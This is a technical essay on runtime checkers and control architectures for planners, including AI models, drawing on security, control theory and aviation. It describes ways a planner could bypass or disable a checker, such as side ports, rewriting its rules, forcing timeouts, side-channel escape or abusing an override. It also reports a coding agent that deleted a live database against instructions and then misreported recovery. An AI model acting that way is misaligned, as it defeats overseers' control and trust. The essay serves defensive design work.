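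### Holding back and inserting actions

Some monitors do more than halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, which can suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action on the program's behalf. The paper requires every monitor to be *sound*, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that a run which already obeys the policy keeps its meaning. Transparency rules out blocking everything.

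The extra powers help enforce the rule that every payment must lead to a service. When the program tries to take a payment, an edit automaton can hold it back. If the program later provides the service, the automaton releases the payment and the service together. If the service never comes, no payment took place, so the rule holds. A halting monitor would have to decide whether to allow the payment at the moment the program tries to take it.

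Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness. Edit automata can also enforce every computable safety property except the one that counts every run as a violation. No monitor can enforce that property, because even doing nothing violates it.

These gains require the monitor to hold an action back without anyone noticing. It can queue a payment request, but not a robot's movement into the road. The program must also be able to continue without the result of the held action, or the program and the monitor will wait for each other. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) objects that it remains unclear how an edit automaton and a system should interact in general. A monitor that inserts actions is also closer to taking over the program than to vetoing its actions.

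Telling the planner about a block and letting it propose something else, as happens at the kerb, is a much milder change. Schneider shows that a checker with this option can enforce exactly the same policies as one that can only halt the planner.

### Events the checker cannot block

A checker can observe many things it cannot prevent, such as the passing of time in the 30-second rule. In control engineering, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) divides the events in a system into *controllable* events, which a supervisor can disable, and *uncontrollable* ones, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. The supervisor observes all events and decides after each one which controllable events to allow next.

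Let *L* be the set of all event sequences that the system could produce, and *K* the set that the designer wants to permit. K̄ is the set of all beginnings of sequences in *K*, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. *K* is *controllable* if:

K̄Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ K̄

In words, whenever an uncontrollable event could follow a permitted beginning, the sequence that includes the event must also be a permitted beginning. Otherwise, the rule relies on the supervisor to prevent an event it cannot prevent.

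When *K* fails this test, the designer has to use a part of *K* that passes. Ramadge and Wonham prove that *K* always contains a single largest controllable part, written *K*↑, which restricts the system no more than necessary but can be empty.

One of their examples is a machine that is idle, working or down. Its events can be called "start", "finish", "overheat" and "repair". If the designer wants the machine never to overheat, the rule permits "start" but forbids "start, overheat". If the supervisor can block only "start", it cannot prevent the machine from overheating after it starts. The supervisor therefore has to block "start" every time, and the machine never runs.

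To do better, the supervisor needs information about when overheating is possible. Suppose the machine is a press with three temperature levels: cool, warm and hot. Each start triggers two strokes that nobody can interrupt. Each stroke raises the temperature by one level, or overheats the press if it is already hot. An idle press cools by one level every ten minutes.

| Temperature at the start | After the first stroke | After the second stroke | Verdict on "start" |
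|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Warm | Hot | Allow |
| Warm | Hot | Overheated | Block |
| Hot | Overheated | – | Block |

Blocking "start" only when the press is hot is not enough to prevent damage, because the rule still allows a start when the press is warm. The first stroke then leaves the press hot with another stroke to come. That second stroke does the damage, and the supervisor cannot block it.

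The calculation of *K*↑ avoids this by working backwards. It first rules out every state where the press is hot with a stroke still to come, because overheating follows. It then rules out the state where the press is warm with two strokes to come, because the first stroke is uncontrollable and leads to a state already ruled out. The event before that is "start", which the supervisor can block, so the calculation ends there. The supervisor allows a start only when the press is cool, so the press waits 20 minutes instead of 10 after each pair of strokes.

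The delivery robot's 9-second rule works the same way. The checker cannot stop an approaching car, so it holds the robot at the kerb while the road directly ahead is still empty. Both calculations depend on an accurate model and accurate readings. For example, a supervisor whose thermometer reads low will allow a start that it should have blocked.

Ramadge and Wonham also show how a supervisor can keep a system from getting stuck. A cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms, and each animal has its own doors. The supervisor can lock every door except one of the cat's. It must keep the animals apart and make sure that both can always get back to their starting rooms. The least restrictive solution lets either animal leave its starting room, but then locks the other in. It also keeps the mouse out of rooms from which the mouse could not return. The supervisor never forces an animal to go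 back, but it always leaves a route open. To do this, it needs a map of the maze, whereas Schneider's monitor has only the record of past steps.

When rules are added one at a time, two supervisors that each leave the system able to finish its task may together prevent it from finishing. A designer therefore has to check the vetoes together as well as individually.

Basin and colleagues bring uncontrollable events into Schneider's theory, and they give conditions that are sufficient as well as necessary. A monitor can enforce a policy if and only if:

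- the policy permits the empty run
- a program can decide whether any finite run is the beginning of a permitted one
- every breach becomes irreparable at a step that the monitor could have blocked

A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins until the time is up. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the passage of time breaks that rule and the monitor cannot block it. Similarly, the monitor cannot enforce "never overheat" for the press as it stands, but it can enforce "start only when cool" by blocking the start.

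A program can run this test on any rule that a finite automaton can express, although the problem is PSPACE-complete and the worst cases take a lot of computation. For rules that need an unlimited stack, like the one about undoing actions in reverse order, no algorithm can decide every case.

### Rules that a program can decide

These results all assume that the checker can recognise the events its rules mention. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. A daily dose limit is easier to check, because a program can add up the milligrams. "Do not mislead the patient" is harder to check than either, because the same sentence may mislead one patient and not another.

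*VerAct* (Nguyen, 2026) tests agents in which a language model proposes each action and a symbolic checker, a program that applies explicit rules, verifies it. In 28,080 episodes with four language models, this design had a success rate of 80.1% and no constraint violations. Performance fell by 41% when the models verified actions themselves, which Nguyen attributes mainly to temporal confusion (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). Guardrails that relied on generated code achieved only 15.4%.

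If the checker applies the same rules that define a violation, it will block every violation unless it has a bug, so the absence of violations is weak evidence of the checker's usefulness. The success rate is more informative, because a checker could also prevent violations by blocking every action. An agent that succeeds in four episodes out of five can still take the actions it needs in most episodes.

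The constraints Nguyen names are medication limits, financial thresholds and operational prerequisites. A program can check these by comparing numbers or confirming that an earlier step took place. The list leaves out rules that call for judgement, such as whether a dose suits a particular patient or whether a customer understood a transfer. The comparison therefore covers only the kind of rule that programs check best and that language models are known to check poorly. A language model might well be better at judging whether a message is threatening, which the 41% figure does not measure.

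Other experiments support the narrower finding. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents that act in physical settings, found that rules about time were the hardest to satisfy, partly because the models miscount steps and make arithmetic errors. One agent satisfied these rules in 20.4% of cases, while an agent with a monitor that checked the rules just before each action satisfied them in 84.0%.

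*SAGE* (2026) tests a symbolic gate that blocks robot actions whose prerequisites are missing, such as picking up an object before locating it. The gate blocked 206 actions on 38 tasks with four models. The simplest planner completed significantly more steps with the gate. Planners that already organised their work attempted fewer such actions, and their gains were too small to distinguish from chance. In *VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of question answering, fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections and optional language-model judges contributed little, though nine corrections is a very small sample.

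Some designers use one component to enforce rules and another to make judgements. *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) pairs a planner for data transfers with a legal checker and an ethical checker. The planner sends its lowest-cost plan to the legal checker, which tests each action against European data-protection rules. For example, if a person has forbidden the transfer of their data outside the EU, the checker rejects any plan that includes such a transfer. The planner then sends the next lowest-cost plan, and continues until it has a set number of legal plans or has no more to send.

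The ethical checker then ranks the legal plans by six criteria, without judging any plan right or wrong. Technical safety comes first, and each later criterion only breaks ties left by the earlier ones. Ranking suits questions of degree, but it is not a veto. If every legal plan is bad, the ethical checker picks the least bad one and the agent carries it out. The legal checker can veto, but it tests actions one by one. It would pass two transfers that are harmless separately but harmful together, unless its database already included the first when it checked the second.

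A checker can also abstain. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats abstention as an adjustable setting for agents that run commands on a computer, with the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. When the checker cannot verify an action, the safe default is to block it, and a designer can send such cases to a person.

### Sorting a list of wishes

A designer can take each wish through four steps.

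1. Describe a log of a single run that would prove a breach. If no finite log could prove it, or if the proof depends on other possible runs, a veto cannot enforce the wish as worded.
2. Ask whether a program could recognise the breach from the evidence available to the checker. If recognising it takes judgement, look for a stricter rule that a program can decide, or send the doubtful cases to a person.
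3. Find the event that completes the breach. If the checker cannot block that event, work backwards to the last one that it can block. If blocking there would stop the system from doing its job, the wish is not enforceable by veto.
4. List what the checker must know at that point. If the proposed action and current readings are enough, the wish is enforceable. If the verdict also depends on earlier events, the wish is enforceable with memory, and the checker has to record those events.

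For the delivery robot, the result might look like this:

| Wish | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive faster than 1 metre per second | Enforceable | The proposed speed settles it |
| Never enter the road when a vehicle is due within 9 seconds | Enforceable | The checker cannot stop the car but can block the crossing |
| Never cross the same road twice within a minute | Enforceable with memory | The checker must record the time of the last crossing |
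| Send no messages after reading a customer's door code | Enforceable with memory | The checker must record that the robot has read the code |
| Average at most one trip through the playground per 100 deliveries | Not enforceable by veto | Later deliveries can always bring the average back down |
| Never be within a metre of a pedestrian | Not enforceable by veto | A pedestrian can walk up to the robot |
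| Deliver every parcel within 30 minutes | Not enforceable by veto | The checker cannot stop the clock |
| Do not frighten anyone | Not enforceable by veto | A program cannot reliably recognise the breach |

A veto can enforce some of the last four rules if they are reworded. "At most one trip through the playground in any 100 consecutive deliveries" is stricter than a limit on the average, and a checker with a record of recent trips can enforce it. "Never drive towards a pedestrian who is less than a metre away" drops the part that depends on the pedestrian. A lower speed limit near people would prevent some of the frights. The delivery deadline has to stay in the planner's objective, where it is again a score to maximise.

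## Leaving the planner no way around the checker

Even an enforceable rule covers only the actions that reach the checker, and the delivery robot's planner may be able to bypass the checker through the technicians' port. Computer security has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. In that setting, a user's program corresponds to the planner and part of the operating system acts as the checker.

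### Anderson's three requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The usual defence, keeping outsiders away from the machine, gave no protection against a legitimate user who wrote and ran a hostile program on it, so Anderson and a panel of specialists looked for a defence inside the machine.

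They settled on the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do. Any mechanism that implements the idea has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The field has called the second requirement *complete mediation* since the mid-1970s. It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also makes designers wary of reusing an earlier check's result, because the permission may have changed since.

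Anderson allows exceptions to the second requirement, but any program exempt from the check counts as part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements. On the delivery robot, software that can drive the wheels through the technicians' port without a check would therefore be part of the checker, and somebody would have to verify it as thoroughly as the rest of it.

A Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system failed on all three counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would not have helped, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too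 many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

Anderson thought that the same kind of machine could be safe if it offered only database queries and trustworthy people had built and maintained all of its software. Problems began once users could write their own programs. Similarly, a planner that picks from ten driving commands is much easier to mediate than one that can write and run code, because the designer can list everything it can attempt.

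A checker built from a large neural network cannot meet the third requirement, since nobody can analyse such a network completely. But a few hundred lines of code can enforce its verdicts by blocking every action it has not passed, and people can verify that this code works even if they cannot verify the checker's judgement.

### How OpenSSH contains a broken part

The study also warned that retrofitting is unlikely to make a system secure. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, is a partial counterexample. The process that handled each connection used to run as the superuser, the account that can do anything on the machine, because checking passwords and opening terminals requires that level of access. A programming error in the code that read network data could therefore give a stranger control of the whole computer.

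Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the program in two, a technique known as *privilege separation*. A monitor process keeps the superuser's powers, and a second process with no special powers handles all the network traffic. Until the user has logged in, the second process can reach only an empty directory in the file system. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which validates the request and carries out the operation itself. For example, the server has to prove its identity with a private key, which the unprivileged process never receives. Instead, the unprivileged process sends the monitor the data to sign and gets back a signature.

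The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed and accepts only the requests that belong to the current stage. At the start, the unprivileged process may request encryption parameters and one signature. After that, it may only submit a user name for validation, and then passwords or other credentials. If it sends a request out of turn, the monitor terminates. This is a rule about sequences, like those Schneider's automata enforce.

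Provos and colleagues reviewed five security flaws that had let attackers gain superuser powers. Three of the flaws could be exploited without logging in. All five were in code that runs without those powers after the split. The programmers did not know about some of the flaws when they wrote the new version, so they cannot have designed it around those. One was in a compression library from another project, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code would have missed it. An attacker who exploits such a flaw still controls the unprivileged process, but that process can do very little before login, and afterwards it has only the powers of the user who logged in.

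The split changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. A login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement error. About a third of the code, counting libraries, still runs with full privileges and needs close auditing. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

In the robot, the equivalent would be a planner process that has no access to the motor controller and can only send requests to a checker and executor that do. The interface between the two sides then needs the most scrutiny, because a compromised planner can send malformed requests to try to trigger a bug in the checker. The split in OpenSSH also depends on the operating system keeping processes apart.

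The monitor in OpenSSH has a simpler job than most checkers because it tests whether a request is valid at the current stage without having to work out its purpose. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process after login can still delete every file that the user may delete. Privilege separation limits what a compromised part can reach, but preventing harm within that reach requires rules about the actions themselves.

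### Other paths to the actuator

A designer can look for ways around the checker by starting from the actuator and listing everything that can drive it. On the robot, the list might include the executor, the technicians' port, a remote-assistance link and a test program left over from development. The planner must have no write access to any of them except through the checker.

Some designers rely only on an instruction to close a path around the checker. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe an incident on the programming platform Replit in July 2025. An AI coding agent that had been told repeatedly not to change anything ran a destructive command on a live database, erasing records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that the data could not be restored. Its single credential worked on both the test and live systems. The instruction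 was only advice in the sense used earlier, and the credential determined what the agent could do. AI companies face such gaps too. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an agent in training had got past a network filter.

The remedy is to take the credential or the wire away from the planner, but this is less convenient. If the robot's port works only after someone turns a switch that disconnects the planner, a technician has to travel to a stuck robot that could previously have been freed remotely. Checking every action also takes time. The delay was negligible in OpenSSH, where privileged requests are rare and small, but it could be substantial for a planner that sends hundreds of motor commands a second.

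### Isolation down to the hardware

Separate programs usually share a processor and leave traces in its caches and other internal structures. One program can sometimes infer from these traces what another is doing. This kind of leak is called a *side channel*. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) assume that a very capable AI model might study its enclosure through side channels and use what it learned to escape. They propose a *hypervisor*, a layer of software that runs beneath other software and supervises it, and special hardware to run it on.

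In this design, the model and the hypervisor run on separate processor cores with separate memory, and no wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network card or a disk, the model must write a request into shared memory and signal a hypervisor core, which examines the request and operates the device. A hypervisor core can also pause the model, read its memory or cut its power. While the model runs, the hardware prevents it from altering or adding to its own program code.

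Meeting the complete-mediation requirement thus depends on how the system is wired. If the hypervisor fails, operators can fall back on physical measures, from disconnecting the power and network cables to destroying the data centre's equipment.

The proposal would need new chips, and Mickens and colleagues give no measurements of its speed. Delays could be a serious problem, because graphics processors do most of a model's computation and the model can reach them only through the hypervisor. A designer might reduce the delays by sending work in large batches, but the hypervisor would then have more to inspect in each request.

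Guillotine describes in detail how to make the checker's verdict binding, but leaves the accuracy of that verdict to others. Mickens and colleagues want mathematical proofs that the hypervisor's software is correct, yet they leave the component that recognises dangerous behaviour as a "black box", even though they count it among the parts that everyone has to trust. If that box contains another large neural network, the trusted part is too large to verify.

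### Write access to the rules

A planner that cannot get around the checker can achieve the same result by changing the checker's rules. The 2017 Triton malware attack on a petrochemical plant showed this. Such plants have one system to run the process and a separate safety controller to shut it down when conditions become dangerous. The attackers reached the safety controller over the plant's network and were able to write to it. Its separate hardware and logic made it independent of faults in the main control system, but not of an intruder who could reach both systems and rewrite the logic that decides when the plant shuts down.

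For the robot, this means storing the rules where the planner cannot write and protecting the channel that delivers new rules. A coding agent may have unnoticed write access to the repository that holds its own checker's rules. Anderson's study warns that people who maintain an operating system can insert a "trap door", a hidden way to switch off its controls, so it extends the security requirements to the tools that build the software.

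Human approval of each change is the usual remedy. In Guillotine, at least five of seven administrators must agree before the model gets more freedom, but three are enough to restrict it. The hypervisor can tighten the restrictions automatically but cannot loosen them. The same scheme would suit a checker's rules, since a model that had deceived four of the seven administrators would still be unable to relax a rule.

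The scheme has two drawbacks. Anyone who deceives three administrators can shut the system down, and if three administrators are on holiday, the other four cannot relax any rule. If the 9-second rule turns out to block harmless crossings at one junction, the robot keeps waiting there until five administrators have reviewed the correction.

### When the plan changes after the check

An approval may no longer apply because the road has changed, or because the planner submits a safe route, gets it approved and then substitutes another. Computer scientists call either case a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap.

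UT Austin recommends tying each approval to one exact action. The program computes a *digest* of the proposal, a short code that changes if any part of the text changes, and the approver signs off on that code. The approval also identifies the approver, expires after 15 minutes and contains a number that the system accepts only once. Just before acting, the program computes the digest again and doesn't run the plan if the digest has changed. This blocks substituted plans, and the single-use number prevents the planner from using an approval twice.

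The digest cannot detect a change in the world, so the program also has to recheck the facts the approval relied on. In the slides' example, an agent wants to publish a make-up quiz for one student, and the approval assumes that the student has not yet attempted it. The program checks this immediately before publishing. If the student has attempted it, the agent has to prepare a new request.

Exact approvals create work. If one score changes after someone approves a batch of grades for 120 students, the digest no longer matches and the whole batch needs approval again. Splitting the batch into 120 approvals would limit the re-approval to one student, but the reviewer would then face 120 requests and might start approving them without reading them.

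A recheck shortens the gap without closing it, because some time always passes between the last reading and the moment the wheels move. The designer can allow for this delay by raising the checker's threshold, but the longer the delay, the more false alarms this causes. If the robot may start up to *d* seconds after the check, and cars travel at a steady speed, the checker has to require that the next car be at least 9 + *d* seconds away at the time of the check. With a delay of 2 seconds, the threshold is 11 seconds, and on a road where a vehicle passes every 10 seconds the robot never crosses. With a delay of half a second, the threshold is 9.5 seconds, and the checker can approve a crossing during the first half second after each vehicle passes.

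### When the checker gives no answer

Checkers crash, lose their connections and run out of time. When no verdict arrives, a system *fails open* if it carries out the plan and *fails closed* if it blocks the plan.

Suppose the robot makes 200 proposals a day, 5 per cent of them harmful, and the checker fails to answer one in every 1,000. If the robot fails closed, waiting whenever the checker doesn't answer, it gets held at the kerb about once every five days. If it fails open, going ahead without an answer, it carries out an unchecked harmful plan about once every 100 days.

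The second figure assumes that failures are random, but a planner may be able to cause them, for example by submitting a plan so long that the checker exceeds its time limit. In a system that fails open, a planner that learns from rewards could learn to do this by trial and error, just as it could learn to disguise a forbidden plan. Failing closed removes the reward for causing failures.

OpenSSH fails closed. Its monitor terminates after an invalid request, and an attacker who sent the request loses the connection. In Guillotine, the hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system powers down and disconnects its cables. UT Austin's slides apply the same principle to human approvers, whose absence must never count as permission. The slides also provide for an emergency override, with stronger proof of identity, extra logging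 and a review afterwards. The override is a deliberate second path to the actuator, so the planner must not be able to use it.

Failing closed reduces availability and, like any other block, needs a safe fallback. A car moving at speed, for example, keeps moving if the system does nothing.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

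The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. When a person drove, this separate safety system could take over from them, but it switched off automatically when Uber's system drove. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands.

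That left Uber's own software, which suppressed braking for one second when it detected an emergency. It defined an emergency as a situation that needed harder braking than its limits allowed in normal driving. During the one-second delay, the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take control, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber had added this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

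| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | Classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each switch discards her earlier positions |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | System recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
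| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Even after the second was over, the software did not brake hard. It was designed to brake at maximum force only if that would prevent the collision, and by then it was too late to prevent it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that switching off the factory system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

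Volvo simulated the crash with the factory braking active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, an independent test body, reproduced the scene on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

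The one-second delay in braking probably mattered less than the disconnection of the car's factory braking system. The recorded speeds imply that the car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared over that distance would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. The factory system would have started braking only slightly earlier, 1.4 seconds before impact, but it could brake harder.

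The factory system failed Anderson's second requirement because it was inactive exactly when the automated planner was driving. Engineers had disconnected it to solve a compatibility problem, so neither an attacker nor the planner had to find a way around it. Uber's replacement let the car keep going while it checked for a false alarm.

Uber resumed testing nine months later with the factory braking switched on. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system's braking command takes priority. It had also removed the suppression period, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften a collision, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking builds up. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how often they would brake needlessly at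 45 mph.

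## Deciding what happens after a veto

A veto helps only if what the machine does next is safe, and a robot halfway across a road or a car at speed can't safely do nothing. The designer therefore has to choose the fallback together with the veto and make sure the fallback still works when a veto occurs.

### A simple controller in reserve

The usual answer in control engineering is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A Simplex system has two controllers and a switch. One controller performs well but is too complex for engineers to verify, perhaps because it contains a neural network. The other performs modestly, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and the switch hands control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple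 one can't recover. The complex controller is the planner, the simple one is the fallback, and the switch acts as both checker and executor.

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A new, fast routine sorts a list and a checker tests the result. If the result is wrong, bubble sort, which is slow but proven, sorts the list again. The final list is correct however the first sort is done, even if a person does it by hand. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, presents Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

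A common alternative is to build several different versions of a component and hope that they don't all fail together. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of class slides on Sha's paper, Foo summarises Sha's objection that splitting the development effort between versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. Sha argues that a simple, reliable core for the critical functions matters more.

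Recovering from a bad attempt at sorting is easy because the original list is still there. A car that has come too close to a wall can't start again from where it was, so a switch on a physical machine has to act before the damage is unavoidable.

### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from the *constraint set*, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set because its brakes can't stop it in time.

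Write *C* for the constraint set and φ(*t*; *x*) for the state the machine reaches after the fallback has run for *t* seconds from state *x*. The recoverable set is then:

*R* = { *x* : φ(*t*; *x*) is in *C* for every *t* ≥ 0 }

φ depends on the fallback, so a different fallback gives a different recoverable set. Suppose the delivery robot is partway across its 7-metre road when the radar detects a car due in 4 seconds. The robot moves at 1 metre per second in either direction and, for simplicity, has no length and can reverse instantly.

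| Distance into the road | Freeze | Reverse to the near kerb | Continue to the far kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | Hit | Clear after 2 s | Hit (needs 5 s) |
| 3.5 m | Hit | Clear after 3.5 s | Clear after 3.5 s |
| 5 m | Hit | Hit (needs 5 s) | Clear after 2 s |

After a veto, heading for the nearer kerb works at all three points, while freezing, the obvious fallback, fails at all of them. If the car were due in 3 seconds, a robot in the middle of the road would be outside the recoverable set of every fallback in the table, so the checker would have had to act earlier.

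For a simple machine, engineers can work out the boundary of the recoverable set in advance. Yang, Islam and colleagues do this with barrier certificates, mathematical proofs that a system starting inside a region will not leave it. For more complicated machines this calculation often becomes intractable, or yields a region much smaller than the true one. The checker can then test individual states by simulation as the machine runs:

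1. Compute the state that the proposed action would lead to one time step from now.
2. Simulate the fallback from that state.
3. Pass the action if the simulated path stays within the constraints and ends somewhere the machine can remain safely.
4. Otherwise, run the fallback from the current state.

The last step is safe because the previous round's check showed that the fallback works from the current state. If the starting point is safe and the model is accurate, the same argument covers every later step. The fallback can end, for example, with a ground vehicle stopped off the road, an aeroplane that can't stop in the air flying in circles, or a spacecraft in a stable orbit. Longer simulations let the planner go further from these end states, but they also accumulate more error.

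Hobbs and colleagues describe a variation in which the fallback controller is also unverified. It proposes escape paths, a monitor checks each one, and the system stores the latest path that passed. If the controller fails to find a new path, the machine follows the stored one. The proof depends on the monitor and the stored path, so even a neural network can propose the escape paths.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

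Aviation engineers call this family of designs *run-time assurance*. Normally they show that every component of an aircraft is reliable before it flies, which is hard to do for a learned controller or for software from another industry. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft, instead allows an unassured function to control the aircraft as long as assured components around it keep the aircraft within fixed bounds.

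A safety monitor watches the aircraft or the unassured function's output and selects which function controls the aircraft. The switch accepts selections only from the monitor and always passes on output from exactly one source. A fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function, may use only data that the system has validated, and its output must be available whenever the monitor selects it. The unassured function therefore cannot operate the switch or feed unvalidated data to the fallback.

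The monitor acts at a threshold inside the outer bounds, which leaves room for the recovery. If the fallback can't return the aircraft to normal operation but keeps it within the bounds, it stays in control. If the aircraft leaves the bounds, the system has failed. ASTM also requires the designer to calculate the conditions in which the protection works:

coverage = (union of the recovery functions' ranges) ∩ (union of the monitors' ranges)

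If a drone's monitor works in winds of up to 15 metres per second but its emergency landing routine works only in winds of up to 10, the system covers winds of up to 10, and the operator may not use it in stronger winds. The formula counts a condition as covered when at least one monitor and at least one recovery function both work in it. The designer must still ensure that both address the same hazard, since a routine for avoiding other aircraft is little help when the monitor has detected a hill.

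ASTM tells designers to quantify the time it takes to detect the problem, start the fallback and complete the recovery. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing methods of designing backup controllers because these methods set no deadline for bringing an unsafe trajectory back on course.

The approach's main attraction is that the proof covers the monitor and the fallback but not the planner. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the planner changes. This is better support than the argument from Goodhart's law for Kunnas's prediction that a checked system stays safe under a more capable planner. The proof holds for a recoverable set that depends only on the machine, its surroundings and the fallback,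 so a planner that could alter any of these, for instance by loading the aircraft beyond its weight limit, would invalidate the proof.

ASTM and Hobbs et al. both warn against using run-time assurance to compensate for a badly designed planner. The fallback keeps the aircraft in the air but doesn't complete the mission, and a planner that needs constant correction would leave the aircraft on its fallback most of the time.

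### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Since 2014, the F-16 has carried a run-time assurance system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an article for the Air Force Research Laboratory. ASTM uses a system of this kind as an example, treating the pilot as the unassured function because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

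The system directly tests whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable set by predicting the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and comparing it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If that path would touch the buffered terrain, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

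In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The manufacturer's account, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder himself.

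The pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery manoeuvre, reduce the buffers for low flying or switch the system off. Auto GCAS is therefore a takeover with an override, and it lacks computational privilege over the pilot. This suits its purpose, because an unconscious pilot doesn't press the override and a conscious pilot who presses it usually has a good reason. A software planner with access to the same switch could learn to use it whenever a recovery reduced its reward.

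The override also helped persuade pilots to accept the system. One said that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a pull-up would scrape the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

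Auto GCAS also does not activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed, so it fails open and leaves the pilot in charge. If it activated with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Failing open is reasonable here because the planner is usually a competent pilot and a mistaken takeover could kill. The designer of a checker for an untrusted software planner can't assume that either condition holds.

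The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. According to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary said the system had saved at least that many when she announced that Israeli F-16s would receive it. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) lists three F-22s in addition to the 12 F-16s.

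These counts come from the system's developers and the aviation press, and they record only successes, not how often the system acted needlessly or failed to act. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes is also a developer's estimate. Still, the aircraft in the 2016 case would almost certainly have crashed without it.

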